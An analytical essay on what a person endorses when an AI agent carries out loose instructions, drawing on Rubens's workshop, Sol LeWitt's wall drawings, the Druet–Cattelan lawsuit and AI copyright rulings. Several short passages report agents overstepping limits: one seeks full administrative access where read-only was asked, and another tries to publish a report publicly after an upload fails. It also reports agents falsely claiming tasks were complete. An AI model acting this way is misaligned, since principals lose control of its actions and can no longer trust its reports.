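# What a principal endorses when an AI agent carries out high-level instructions

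## Delegated work in studios, on building sites and by AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes many steps towards a goal, using tools, with limited supervision. Many agents write software, and a typical instruction to one is "fix the failing tests". According to *How Claude Code works*, the AI company Anthropic's guide to its own coding agent, the agent may then run the tests (small programs that check whether a larger one behaves as it should), read the error messages, find and read the files that seem to be at fault, edit them, and run the tests again. The programmer gets back a set of changed files. To produce them, the agent has decided whether the fault lay in the program or in the test, whether to repair the cause or work around it, and what to call each new function. The programmer made none of these decisions, but she will probably still add the changes to her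 employer's product under her own name, which raises the question of which parts are hers.

Painters, sculptors, architects and engineers have long put their names to things that other people made. In the terms of law and economics, the principal is the person or body on whose instructions and behalf somebody works, and the agent is whoever or whatever carries out the instructions, such as a studio assistant, a metalworking firm, a building contractor or an AI system. Computer-security researchers use "principal" more loosely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies it to every party whose authority matters when an agent uses a tool, including the agent itself. The paper still treats the human at the top as the source of legitimate authority, and it calls for every consequential action to be traceable to that person, to stay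 within what she delegated, and to be open to challenge afterwards.

Latitude means the decisions an instruction leaves to the agent. "Fix the failing tests" leaves many, while an order to change one name in one file leaves almost none. Anthropic encourages its customers to leave plenty of latitude by briefing the agent as they would a capable colleague and letting it work out which files to read and which commands to run.

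A principal endorses a piece of work when she stands behind it, which can mean three easily confused things. She may have intended the work or some feature of it. She may have reviewed and accepted it. Or she may have to answer for it, meaning that she owes other people an explanation and a justification. All three are normally true of someone who writes her own letter, so there is little reason to separate them until someone else does the writing.

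*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of a research group who has an AI agent manage her professional correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Each refusal has a respectable reason, such as a slot already taken or a peripheral topic. Over a week, though, the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, because students tend to write at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have booked the slots. The group leader neither intended nor reviewed this pattern, and she regards looking after her students as part of her job. A student who has spent the week trying to see her can still fairly ask her to account for it.

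The same inbox contains other combinations. A brush-off to a stranger selling conference places is exactly what she intended, though she never saw it. She read another reply and let it go out with a phrase she would not have chosen, so she accepted it, but it began as someone else's idea.

Answering for something is also different from being to blame for it. Baum and colleagues allow the group leader two good replies to the student. She can justify the refusals by showing that the other appointments had to come first. Or she can concede that her instructions should have protected supervision meetings and offer an excuse, for instance that she could not reasonably have foreseen the pattern. She may be to blame only if both replies fail.

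### How an AI agent carries out an instruction

The language model inside an agent produces only text. An ordinary program around it, the harness, does the rest. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's instruction with a good deal of other text and sends it all to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a command or opening a file. The harness carries out any tool request, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back. One instruction can set off hundreds of these rounds. On bigger jobs the model may write a plan and revise it along the way, and Codex has a built-in tool for this. The loop ends when the model produces a message to the user without requesting another tool.

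Much of the text that steers the model comes from someone other than the principal. The vendor contributes standing instructions, tool descriptions and notes on what the agent may touch, and a project file may hold rules that a colleague wrote months ago. Anthropic tells users that if its agent follows a rule they never wrote, such as adding a line that credits the agent as co-author of a change, the harness may have inserted that rule. So a feature that the principal did not choose may have been chosen by the vendor rather than the model. The principal's own instructions can also be lost, because a model can take in only so much text at once. When a long job approaches that limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may drop out.

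The principal receives both the work and the agent's report on it. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main product is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, yet every turn ends with a message like "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The message is much quicker to read than the code, but it can be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite tests of deployed agents in which some reported a task complete while the system showed that it was not.

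Whether the agent stops to ask permission depends mostly on a setting. OpenAI's documentation from March 2026 describes a preset in which Codex edits files and runs commands freely inside the working folder but asks before it edits anything outside the folder or runs a command that needs the network. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a manual setting in which Claude Code asks before most edits, commands and network connections. In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace manual as the default with "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. Most interactive sessions now start in auto mode, which also nudges the agent to carry on without stopping for clarifying questions.

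Some of the actions that this second model has blocked show how broadly an agent can interpret an instruction. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone at the company asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control of the account. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Both actions served the instruction in a sense, but it is hard to imagine anyone asking for either.

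A principal can give her approval before, during or after all this, and what she approves is different each time.

The principal can approve a plan before the work starts. The agent explores, writes a proposal and normally leaves the source files alone until she agrees to it. She can edit the proposal or send it back. xAI's coding-agent guide, *Plan Mode*, recommends this for unclear requirements and major restructuring, and advises against it for obvious fixes. An approved plan settles the direction but few of the hundreds of small choices that follow, and the principal approves it before she has seen any of the resulting code.

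During the work, she can approve or reject a single action after seeing exactly what it is, such as a command that deletes a particular folder. She could approve two hundred such actions without having an opinion on their combined result. According to Anthropic's figures, users approve 97% of single actions but reject 39% of plans.

Afterwards, she can check the finished work and approve it. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent "hands back something it believes works". She sees the actual result, though usually not the alternatives the agent passed over, and for some actions the check comes too late. Claude Code can restore a file it has edited, but it cannot restore a database in the same way or take back a change to a live website.

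### Three older practices

In the painters' workshops of early modern Europe, the master decided what a picture should look like, assistants did much of the painting, and the picture left the workshop as the master's work. This was easy to arrange because painters built up oil paintings in layers. An assistant could lay in the shapes and the first dull colours and the master could add the last ones, or the two could take turns. Museo del Prado's *Rubens's Workshop*, the museum's account of its 2024–25 exhibition, describes everything that left Peter Paul Rubens's studio, including copies, as a product of his "brand". Schmiedlechner's *Modi Operandi in Rubens's Workshop* finds that a well-known painter's name stood for a whole workshop, and that the master was expected to vouch for the result through skill and supervision, whoever had painted it.

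In the 1960s, it became common for artists to have others make their work from instructions. The artist draws up a plan, which may be a technical drawing, a scale model or a few written sentences, and a fabricator makes the object. Sol LeWitt, for example, wrote instructions for wall drawings that other people drew. Fabricators often have skills the artist lacks, such as welding or casting, and the artist may not be present when they use them. The work still carries the artist's name, sometimes with a signed certificate.

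A building project divides the deciding, making and signing among more people. An architect or engineer leads the design, employees and consultants produce most of the drawings and calculations, and a contractor builds from them. In the United States, a licensed professional signs the technical documents and stamps them with a personal seal. She may seal other people's work only if she had responsible control of it, meaning enough authority over it and enough knowledge of it to take professional responsibility for it. The seal covers the documents, while the contractor remains responsible for construction faults such as bad concrete.

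These practices are useful for thinking about AI agents because in each of them a person puts their name to work done by others, and people have argued for generations (or decades, in the case of fabrication) about what that commits them to. The stage at which they do so also varies. A workshop master could look at the finished canvas before it left the studio. An artist who works by instruction commits herself when she issues the plan. An engineer seals the drawings before construction begins. A principal with an AI agent can do any of these, and her approval alone doesn't show which she did.

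### Where AI agents differ from human ones

Short instructions were enough in the older practices because the people who received them already knew most of what they needed. A studio assistant had learned the trade and then his master's way of practising it. Schmiedlechner cites a Utrecht guild rule of 1641 that forbade workshop staff to paint in any style but the master's, and according to the Rubenshuis, the museum in the painter's Antwerp home, the young Anthony van Dyck mastered Rubens's style so well that he often stood in for him. Little of this knowledge was written down, and perhaps it could not have been. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, the things people know but cannot tell, to argue that instructions to an AI system never capture everything an expert knows about a task. Weiss therefore recommends delegating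 a whole task only once the user understands it well, and even then checking at least a sample of the results, because the user may otherwise drift into accepting whatever the system produces.

Baum and colleagues write that an AI agent, unlike a human colleague, has no professional socialisation and inherits no tacit knowledge of the organisation, so the principal has to spell out in advance the purposes and commitments that a colleague would have absorbed. That seems right about the habits of a particular studio or firm. It is less convincing about a trade in general, since a model trained on vast amounts of code and prose has picked up many conventions that nobody needs to explain. An agent can also acquire some local knowledge. Each new session of Claude Code begins without the earlier conversation, but the agent loads a file of project instructions and some notes that it saved from previous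 work. In *BLK-Assist*, Grimes and Harrison (2026) went further and trained image generators on a single artist's own pictures. They liken the result to an assistant in the workshops of Raphael or Rubens, but most people who give an agent a one-line instruction have not trained it in this way.

A master could also question an assistant. A manager who suspects a misunderstanding can ask a subordinate whether she sees why something matters, judge her understanding from the answer, and expect the conversation to change what she does next week. An AI agent will also answer such a question, often fluently, but Baum and colleagues worry that the conversation is not guaranteed to change the dispositions that produced the mistake, and that the agent may have no record of it by the next session.

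A principal who delegates to people can share responsibility with them. An assistant who ruins a canvas can lose his job, a fabricator can face a claim for breach of contract, and a staff engineer may have her own licence to lose. With their wages and reputations at stake, they have a reason to take care. An AI agent has nothing comparable to lose. Part of the responsibility may go to the company that supplies it. Baum and colleagues hold the provider answerable when the principal gave adequate instructions and supervised conscientiously but the system failed to follow the instructions. Most of the rest falls on the principal, who has no human worker to share it with and may know less about how the work was done than a workshop master did.

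How much of the delegated work a principal endorses depends on which of three views one takes. On the plan view, she endorses whatever faithfully carries out her plan, including details she never thought of. On the acceptance view, she endorses only what she controlled in detail or knowingly accepted. On the authority view, she answers for everything the agent does within the authority she gave it, whether or not she knew of it.

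## The view that the principal endorses whatever carries out her plan

Sol LeWitt gave the plan view its best-known defence in *Paragraphs on Conceptual Art* (1967). He described a way of working in which the artist makes every decision in advance and "the execution is a perfunctory affair". The artist picks a basic form and some rules for using it, and then "the plan would design the work". LeWitt distrusted taste and thought that any choice left until the making lets in whim, so he wanted as few of those choices as possible. He thought the artist need not even reject a result that looks wrong. If the planner really has decided everything, it is easy to see why the finished work is his.

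LeWitt stopped describing execution as free of decisions once other people were drawing on walls for him. In "Doing Wall Drawings" (1971), which Legg (1978) reprinted in the exhibition catalogue *Sol LeWitt*, he wrote that the draftsman makes decisions "within the plan, as part of the plan". Each person draws a line differently and understands words differently, so the same instructions lead to different drawings. Even the same draftsman following the plan twice would make two different works. The artist cannot foresee any of this, but the drawing is still "the artist's art, as long as the plan is not violated". If the draftsman does violate the plan, he becomes the artist, and his drawing is a parody of the original idea.

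LeWitt's 1971 essay is more useful for delegated work than his 1967 one, which based his claim to the result on his having decided everything. In 1971 he claimed the result even though he had left some things undecided.

### From a written instruction to a finished wall

*Like a musical score* (Roberts, 2012) reconstructs LeWitt's 1972 exhibition at CalArts, an art school in California. LeWitt did not go there. He sent Tim Zuck, the student who ran the gallery, a floor plan marked with the position of each wall drawing. In a note, he told Zuck to recruit as many students as he liked but to make sure they took the work seriously. Six students signed up.

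One of them, Matt Mullican, chose Wall Drawing #127. The instruction was for one person to draw a single line, as long as possible, without taking the pencil off the wall. The line could cross itself. Mullican realised that an ordinary pencil would soon go blunt, so he bought a mechanical one. He put a chair close to the wall so that he could sit now and then without lifting the pencil, and he kept going for a day. The finished drawing, which he called "a shadow of my body", was dark where he had worked level with his shoulders and torso and much paler above and below.

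LeWitt had not asked for a shadow, and Mullican does not seem to have intended to draw one. It resulted from the rule against lifting the pencil and from how far Mullican could reach. On the plan view, LeWitt still endorses the shadow, because an unbroken line can vary in darkness and he had not specified tone, but he would not endorse a near-identical drawing for which Mullican had lifted the pencil to take a break. It is harder to say whether a day was "as long as possible", since a more determined person might have continued for two.

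Mullican had to work out for himself how much latitude he had, but LeWitt stated it in the instructions for some of the location drawings. Most location drawings use words to fix positions on the wall. A line might run from the midpoint of the left side toward the midpoint of the right side, and anyone can check it against the instructions. But Vacchio (2021), who directed research for the complete catalogue of the wall drawings, describes a group whose instructions include the sentence "The specific locations are determined by the drafter." Every installation of these looks completely different, as LeWitt expected.

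The drafter's choice of position is part of such a plan. Nobody can carry out the plan without choosing, and a drafter who telephoned LeWitt to ask where the points should go would be failing to follow the instruction. So a position the drafter picks has the same standing as one LeWitt specified exactly. The plan view is strongest here because the principal wanted somebody else to decide and said so beforehand.

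It is less clear that the same applies to matters an instruction doesn't address. For Wall Drawing #32, LeWitt asked two people to draw in separate rooms, out of each other's sight. Richards Jarden, then a student at the Nova Scotia College of Art and Design in Halifax, told Roberts how he and his teacher Gerald Ferguson had carried this out in 1970. They noticed that nothing required the rooms to be in the same building, so each drew his half in his own apartment, in different parts of town. LeWitt probably never found out. He might have been amused, but he had not given them that choice in the way he let the drafter of a location drawing choose the position.

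### The comparison with a musical score

LeWitt often compared his wall drawings to musical scores. A score fixes the notes but leaves the touch and some of the timing to the player. A performance with an unusual touch is still a performance of that piece. In a 1971 interview that Roberts quotes, LeWitt said he tried to make a plan "specific enough so that it comes out more or less as I want" while leaving people free to interpret it. The comparison also explains how a wall drawing can be in several places at once. When museums in New York and Santa Barbara both asked to borrow one from the Los Angeles County Museum of Art, LeWitt agreed that all three could show it at the same time.

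A concert audience, however, credits the pianist as well as the composer, and blames wrong notes on the pianist alone. LeWitt also credited the people who carried out his plans. His cataloguing system, according to Vacchio, names the people who first drew each work and those who drew every later installation, though he always kept full authorship for himself. But he did not blame errors on them alone, writing in 1971 that all wall drawings contain errors and that "they are part of the work".

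This is hard to reconcile with LeWitt's rule that a drawing becomes someone else's if the plan is violated. Presumably he meant to allow some deviation. If a line wavers when the drafter was trying to keep it straight, LeWitt accepts the wobble as his, but a drafter who decides to draw circles instead has abandoned the plan. "Doing Wall Drawings" gives no rule for deciding when a slip is bad enough to count as a violation.

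### What the view claims

On the plan view, if the finished work carries out the principal's plan, she endorses every feature of it, including features the plan did not require and features she did not foresee, see or like. The test applies to the whole result, because features that are each permitted can together break the plan. For example, if a programmer allows an agent to add one new software library, the agent may add either of two libraries but not both. Of the three things endorsement can mean, this is the closest to intending, because the principal intends to get one of the results her plan permits and stands behind whichever one she gets.

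What the principal endorses then depends on whether her words or her meaning settle what the plan permits. LeWitt had to choose between the two in 1971, when he sent the Halifax college written instructions for a set of prints. One instruction told the student to place fifty small dots on the surface at random and then "connect each dot with a straight line". Zuck, a student there, dropped rubber washers onto paper to place the dots and joined each dot to the next from left to right, which takes 49 lines. LeWitt had meant every dot to be joined to every other dot, which takes 1,225.

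According to Roberts, LeWitt at first balked at signing this print and another by Jarden that looked uncannily like a Frank Stella, but he then approved both because the students had done what he had written. Later that year he used a similar instruction for a wall drawing in Boston, this time specifying that every point should connect to every other.

LeWitt held himself to his words, at some disadvantage to himself, and corrected the mistake by rewriting the plan. But he had not intended Zuck's zigzag in any ordinary sense of "intended". A principal who goes by her words, as he did, knows before the work begins what she will be endorsing. If she goes by her meaning instead, she stays closer to what she intended, but she may not find out what she meant until she sees the result.

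### Who may carry out the plan

Anyone who could use a pencil and follow a written instruction could execute many of the early wall drawings. Over time, ownership and skill both limited who could execute one. The owner of a wall drawing receives a certificate, which Legg describes as a photograph of the drawing with written instructions, and the right to execute the drawing on a wall of the owner's choice. Somebody who draws the same lines at home has followed the plan just as faithfully but has no such right. So following the plan is not enough to secure LeWitt's endorsement, since the drafter also needs permission to use it. Certificates can also lead to disputes, as they did between the sculptor Donald Judd and the collector Giuseppe Panza.

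Caniglia's *Peace or misery*, an account of how the Walker Art Center in Minneapolis installed three wall drawings, shows the part that skill came to play. Two of LeWitt's trusted drafters, Sachi Cho and Chip Allen, worked with two members of the museum's crew, and the four spent about 525 hours on the drawings. On walls some sixteen feet high, they aimed for about nine lines to the inch, drawing three at a time with pencil leads taped together. They practised handing a line from one person to another so that the join would not show. They lifted stray graphite with drafting tape and never used an eraser, because erasers leave a sheen on the wall. When a seam in the wall showed through, they decided to leave it. Cho kept telling the others that the lines should not look too perfect.

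A written instruction of a sentence or two is too short to include most of this. Cho and Allen brought it with them, as an unwritten part of the plan. A member of the museum's crew told Caniglia that LeWitt wanted trained people for his later work because the character of the person drawing would affect it.

When part of a plan is unwritten, an outsider can't easily tell whether a drawing carries it out. In *A Sol LeWitt wall drawer* (2009), Scanlan describes a case from the spring of 2007 at Dia:Beacon, a museum in New York State. The drafters of Wall Drawing 271 had followed the guidelines, but LeWitt did not think the drawing was good enough. The wall was sanded, repainted and redrawn, in Scanlan's words, "Because Sol said so".

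A defender of the plan view could reply that the first version must have broken some standard that a trained drafter would recognise. Perhaps it did, but if such a standard is identified only when the artist dislikes the result, no result could count against the view. It is simpler to suppose that LeWitt kept a veto, which he seldom used, and that following his plan was not always enough.

### An AI agent with a written specification

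Suppose a programmer gives an AI agent a written specification for a new export function. The function must write every customer record to a spreadsheet with five named columns, put dates in year-month-day order, add no outside libraries and leave all the existing tests passing. The agent names the function, sorts the rows by surname and processes the records a thousand at a time. These choices are not in the specification but are compatible with it, so on the plan view she endorses them. If the agent also installs an outside library, she does not endorse that, even if she adds the code to her employer's product without noticing the library. If she had written "use whatever batch size runs fastest", the batch size would be like a position in a location drawing, and choosing it would be part of doing as she asked.

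One practical advantage of such a test is that a colleague could apply it a year later with only the specification and the code, without asking what anybody had been thinking. The test also suggests a remedy when a result is permitted but unwelcome, which is to rewrite the sentence, as LeWitt did with the dots. If the file includes people who closed their accounts years ago, for example, the principal should rewrite her instruction, because "every customer record" covers them.

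This view again has trouble with what the instructions leave unsaid. The agent mentioned earlier, which could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site, may well have had no written instruction against doing so. A strictly literal plan view would imply that the principal endorses the attempt, which is absurd. LeWitt's drafters kept within limits that nobody had to write down. The programmer cannot be sure which of these limits her agent will keep to, so she has to write down more of them than LeWitt did or accept that part of her plan exists only in her head.

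### The maker's objection

Makers do not always agree that the work belongs to the planner. Daniel Druet, a French sculptor who spent decades making wax figures of celebrities for the Musée Grévin in Paris, also made wax figures for the Italian artist Maurizio Cattelan between 1999 and 2006. These include the pope in *La Nona Ora*, who lies on the floor as if struck by a meteorite, and the small kneeling Hitler of *Him*. Cattelan exhibited them under his own name, and Druet went to court to be declared their sole author. Noce (2022), in *Paris court rejects wax sculptor's claim he is the true creator*, reports that Druet's claim covered eight sculptures and sought €6 million, while a legal commentary on Artquest, a British advice site for artists, reports nine sculptures and €4.5 million.

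Druet said that Cattelan had given him only "vague indications" and that he was free to add his own touch. Cattelan's side said the instructions were detailed. There was apparently no written contract, according to Artquest, though Druet had engraved his signature on each figure. Cattelan's lawyer argued that "the fabrication of the work is secondary to the conception", a position close to LeWitt's in 1967. The lawyer for Cattelan's gallery, Perrotin, stressed the staging. Cattelan had put the pope on the floor, cut the figure's legs, pinned it under a stone and shattered a glass canopy over it.

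Strictly, the plan view makes the precision of the instructions irrelevant to whether Cattelan endorses the figures. A looser plan would permit more results, and he would endorse any of them, including whatever face Druet gave the pope. In court, though, the defence did not rely on the idea that vague instructions would have been enough. Noce reports that the judges found the instructions precise, sometimes to the millimetre. Both sides seem to have accepted that the maker's claim is stronger when the instructions leave more open.

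Whoever carries out an instruction surely deserves credit for what they add to it. "Make a wax figure of the pope" does not specify the pope's expression, so whoever supplies a convincing one has added something. But a person can endorse a feature that someone else deserves credit for, as LeWitt did whenever he listed his drafters by name and kept the authorship.

On 8 July 2022 the Paris court held Druet's claims inadmissible because he had not sued Cattelan. He had sued the gallery, a publisher and the Monnaie de Paris, the mint that had exhibited the works in 2016–17. French law presumes that the author of a work is the person under whose name it is made public, unless someone proves otherwise. The Art Newspaper France's *Affaire Maurizio Cattelan Daniel Druet débouté* (2022) quotes the court's reasoning that Druet could not take the benefit of this presumption away from Cattelan in a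 case to which Cattelan was not a party. The ruling was therefore narrower than a victory for planners over makers. The court ordered Druet to pay the defendants €20,000 in all.

On 5 June 2024, the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the decision for the same reason, according to Paint and Painting's *Daniel Druet loses again against Maurizio Cattelan* (2024). That appears to be the last ruling in the case.

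In the passages reported in Finestre sull'Arte's *Cattelan also wins case on appeal against sculptor who made his works*, both courts found that Cattelan alone had directed how the figures were placed and presented, with no involvement from Druet. Druet had never claimed the staging, and this finding doesn't establish how much freedom he had in modelling a face. Because Druet asked to be recognised as sole author, neither court had to decide whether a maker with real latitude might be a co-author. According to the abstract of a legal commentary in Jurisquare's *Volume 2023* (2023), the reasons for the 2022 decision were exclusively procedural, and Druet would probably not have won recognition as sole author on the merits either. The case therefore lends the plan view little support, because the presumption that protected Cattelan depends on whose name was on the work and would have protected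 him just as well if he had given Druet no plan.

### A plan that permits almost anything

Druet's objection about vagueness is stronger when the instruction really is vague. Suppose the programmer tells her agent to "make the export better". The agent might speed it up, redesign the file or rewrite the whole thing in another programming language, and each could pass as carrying out the instruction. On the plan view, she endorses whichever one she gets. But almost any result would have carried out the instruction, so it means very little that this one did.

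LeWitt's loosest plans were much tighter than that. For Wall Drawing #35, made at Oberlin College in Ohio in 1970, he asked for straight lines, each at a right angle to the one before. The drafter chose where to start, which way to go and when to stop, and two students produced two different-looking walls. But a single curve, or a join that isn't a right angle, breaks the plan, so almost every drawing ever made would fail to satisfy it. In Wall Drawing #43, which Vacchio describes, four drafters put lines wherever they liked for as long as the gallery's owners would pay them, but LeWitt still set the number of people, the colours and a minimum of eight hours each.

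A defender could read the principal's unstated purposes into the vague instruction. But the instruction is only four words long, so nearly all of the plan would be unstated, and she could disown any result she disliked by citing an unstated purpose that it failed to serve. Alternatively, the defender could say that endorsement comes in degrees and weakens as the instruction permits a wider range of results. That fits what both sides in Druet's case assumed, but it requires a way to measure how much an instruction rules out.

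The remaining option is to hold that a principal who gives an open-ended instruction is bound by whatever the agent does to carry it out. This is plausible as a view about who has to answer for the work. But then she is bound by the result because she gave the agent the job, and her four-word instruction adds almost nothing.

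## The view that she endorses only what she controlled or accepted

LeWitt could leave a wall drawing to others once he had written the instruction, whereas Rubens usually supervised the people who painted the pictures he had planned. Freedberg's *Peter Paul Rubens* describes Rubens's normal order of work. He first jotted down ideas for the composition in pen and ink, then made an oil sketch that fixed the composition and colours more firmly. Unless he meant to paint the picture himself, he gave the sketch to his assistants, often with more finished chalk drawings of single figures or architectural details to copy. He supervised them "to a greater or lesser extent" and changed what he thought needed changing. If the commission required it, he finished the picture himself, adding highlights, improving draperies and giving some life to the faces.

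Rubens controlled a picture most tightly where he had drawn it most fully. An assistant with a chalk drawing of an old man's head had little to decide about the head, but more to decide about the trees behind it if the oil sketch only hinted at them. Rubens could also take control later by correcting what he saw. He accepted an assistant's work whenever he looked at it, could have changed it, and let it stand. The finishing touches involved both control and acceptance, because when he chose to repaint a face, he also chose to leave the arm next to it.

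How much of this happened depended on the job. Freedberg writes that Rubens finished all but the cheapest productions himself. When he designed a tapestry, weavers worked from full-size drawings based on his sketches, so the finished cloth had none of his brushwork. His attention must have varied as well. Otto Sperling, a Danish doctor who visited the studio in 1621, found him painting, supervising his assistants, dictating a letter and having Tacitus read aloud to him, all at once. Rubens then began chatting to his visitors too. Sperling was amazed, but a buyer might have worried that Rubens wasn't paying enough attention to the assistant painting their picture.

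On the acceptance view, what Rubens endorses varies in the same way. He endorses a face that he retouched and an arm that he inspected and left unchanged. He does not endorse a clumsy tree in the background of a cheap copy he never looked at, even if the tree fairly matches his sketch, whereas on the plan view he would. Rubens's name does not show what he endorsed, since it covered the whole workshop's output. Buyers wanted to know what the name meant for a particular picture, and in 1618 Rubens graded the pictures he was offering an English collector by how much of each he had painted.

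On this view, either control or acceptance is enough for endorsement, and a person can have one without the other. She may paint a picture and then hate it, or approve of one that somebody else painted. Two philosophers and two copyright scholars differ in how much weight they give to each condition.

### Deciding that the work is good enough

K. E. Gover, a philosopher at Bennington College, argues in the book *Art and Authority* (2018) that an artist needs two intentions to be the full author of a work. Gover calls this the dual-intention theory. Fileva explains in a review of the book, also titled *Art and Authority*, that the artist first makes something on purpose, then looks at it again and decides whether it is good enough to put her name to.

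Gover's example is the painter Helen Frankenthaler, who rejected some of her own canvases. She had made them deliberately, so they were not by-products like the shavings from a carpenter's drill. But she did not think them worthy of her name, so on Gover's theory she was not their author in the full sense. A rival theory holds that an artist is responsible for a work simply because her intentions produced it, which gives no way to distinguish the rejected canvases from the ones she was happy to exhibit. An artist can also refuse work that other people made for him, as Judd did when he disowned pieces that a collector had fabricated from his plans.

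Gover requires both intentions, so a decision to accept is not enough on its own. Sherrie Levine photographed Walker Evans's photographs and exhibited the results as her own works. Gover regards such art as derivative and presumptively unfair. Fileva concludes that making must matter more than approving, because many people can approve a good first draft but few can produce one. That is a good reason not to call Levine the author of Evans's pictures, but she can still endorse them, as LeWitt endorsed lines that his drafters deserved credit for.

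### Accepting in public

Gover's second intention is a state of mind, so other people may have trouble finding out whether the artist ever had it. Irvin (2005), in *The Artist's Sanction in Contemporary Art*, avoids this difficulty by looking at acts that others can observe. In Irvin's term, an artist sanctions a feature of her work when she fixes it through such acts, for example by exhibiting an object, giving it a title or writing to a curator.

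Irvin's main example is *Time and Mrs. Tiber* (1976) by the Canadian artist Liz Magor, a set of shelves holding jars of preserves. Magor found about half of the jars in an abandoned house and filled the rest herself. Soon after the National Gallery of Canada acquired the work in 1977, some jars began to go mouldy, and a microbiologist later found botulism in seven of the jars Magor had filled. Magor had said that the work was about decay and that the gallery should throw it out once it was no longer fit to show. She later agreed to preservatives, made replacement jars, and decided that the gallery should keep the remains for scholars. Irvin argues that this last decision changed the work itself. If a curator had made that decision without her, it would have changed only what happened to the jars.

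Irvin compares an artist's sanction to a contract. Someone on a used-car lot who tells the salesperson "I'm going to buy that car" may have made a binding agreement, but not if she says it to a friend while the salesperson is on the telephone. Both contracts and sanctions depend on the words, the setting and the local conventions, so an artist can sanction a feature that conflicts with what she intended. Often she need not say anything to sanction a feature. If she exhibits a canvas with a patch of crimson in the bottom right corner, the crimson is part of the work, and she cannot remove it from the work by announcing that it doesn't count. The back of the canvas is normally not part of the work, because paintings hang with their backs to the wall and the artist knows this.

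This makes acceptance fairly easy to check, but acceptance no longer requires knowledge. If an assistant added the crimson overnight and the artist sent the canvas off without looking, she has presumably still sanctioned the addition. Anyone who thinks a principal endorses only what she knowingly accepted has to add a knowledge requirement to Irvin's account.

### Controlling how the work is done

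Ginsburg and Budiardjo's *Authors and Machines* (2019) makes control central to authorship under American copyright law. It argues that an author has to conceive the work, which takes a detailed creative plan and not just an idea, and has to execute it or control whoever does. An assistant counts as her agent, much as a typist does, if she constrains the assistant's choices and the assistant stays within what she delegated.

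Her control has to extend to how the assistant does the job. In a 1991 case, a man named Andrien had told a printer in detail how to prepare a map of a seaside community and had supervised the work closely. The court held that he was the author although he had not drawn the map himself. A producer named Geshwind lost a similar claim in 1990. He had given an animator a topographical map and other information for a fifteen-second computer animation of a flight over Japan. He reviewed the sequence, suggested changes and had the right to reject it, but he could not make the animator follow his suggestions, and the animator did not always do so. The court named the animator as the sole author.

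Ginsburg and Budiardjo allow for accidents. They repeat Plutarch's story of a painter who could not get the foam at a horse's mouth right, threw his sponge in a rage, and found that the splash produced the effect he wanted. The painter may adopt the splash as his own because he threw the sponge. But a police officer who picks out a good likeness of a suspect from security footage does not become the author of the image, because she had no part in making it.

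Ginsburg and Budiardjo hold that an author need not see the result. Suppose a wildlife photographer chooses a camera, a lens and a position in the jungle, sets a timer, leaves and never comes back. On their account, he is the author of whatever pictures the camera takes, including ones he could never have expected. Gover's theory implies that he cannot be the full author of these pictures, because he has never decided whether they are any good. On Irvin's theory, he has sanctioned nothing, because he has presented nothing to anyone.

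The artist Agnieszka Kurant makes sculptures by feeding coloured crystals to termites, which build mounds in those colours. She has no control over the shapes, and Ginsburg and Budiardjo think the mounds most likely have no author in law. Kurant could still endorse any of them by looking at it and putting it in a gallery. Copyright gives an author exclusive rights over what she created, so it makes sense for the law to require more control for authorship than a person needs to endorse something.

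### What a prompt does not control

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concludes that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give the user enough control to make her the author of the output. The output may omit things she asked for and include things she didn't, and the same prompt may produce something different each time.

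The report illustrates this with a picture of a cat. The prompt described a bespectacled, pipe-smoking cat in a highly detailed wooden setting, and the system supplied the cat but not the setting, according to Bounding Into Comics' *US Copyright Office Declares Generative AI Can’t Be Protected By Copyright*. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists some details nobody had specified, including the cat's pose and expression, the clothes under its robe and an incongruous human hand.

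Some image generators let the user set a "seed", a number that starts the process off, and then get nearly the same picture again from the same prompt. The seed only lets her repeat a result, so she can get the same cat twice without having had any say in its expression. She still doesn't control how the system gets from her words to one particular picture, especially how it fills in details she didn't specify.

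The Office doesn't think that writing more prompts solves this. It compares that effort to the "sweat of the brow" that the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 was no substitute for originality. In the Office's opinion, a user who keeps revising her prompt still ends up accepting the system's interpretation of it, and accepting something doesn't make her its author. She can claim copyright in her creative changes to the output, in the way she selects and arranges it, or in work of her own that is still visible in it. By that standard, Rubens would get credit for the face he retouched but not for the arm he only approved.

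The courts have ruled only on the easier question of whether an AI system can be an author, not on what a person who wrote prompts can claim. Stephen Thaler tried to register an image he described as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine". A federal court upheld the Office's refusal in 2023 because, by his own account, Thaler had played no role in generating the image. An appeals court agreed in 2025, and the Supreme Court has since declined to hear the case. According to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), it now appears settled that an AI system cannot be the recognised author of a copyrighted work.

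Jason Allen's case may settle that. Allen used more than 600 prompts on the AI platform Midjourney to refine an image that won first place in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* recounts that the Copyright Office asked him to leave the Midjourney-generated parts out of his claim and refused to register the work when he would not. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren’t Enough* reports that Allen compares Midjourney to a camera and relies on an 1884 Supreme Court decision that recognised the photographer Napoleon Sarony as the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde. But Sarony had posed Wilde, picked the costume and arranged the light himself, whereas Allen could only ask Midjourney for such things and see what it produced.

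The case was still pending in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) had noted in March that neither the courts nor the responsible agencies had drawn a clear line on how much a human must contribute.

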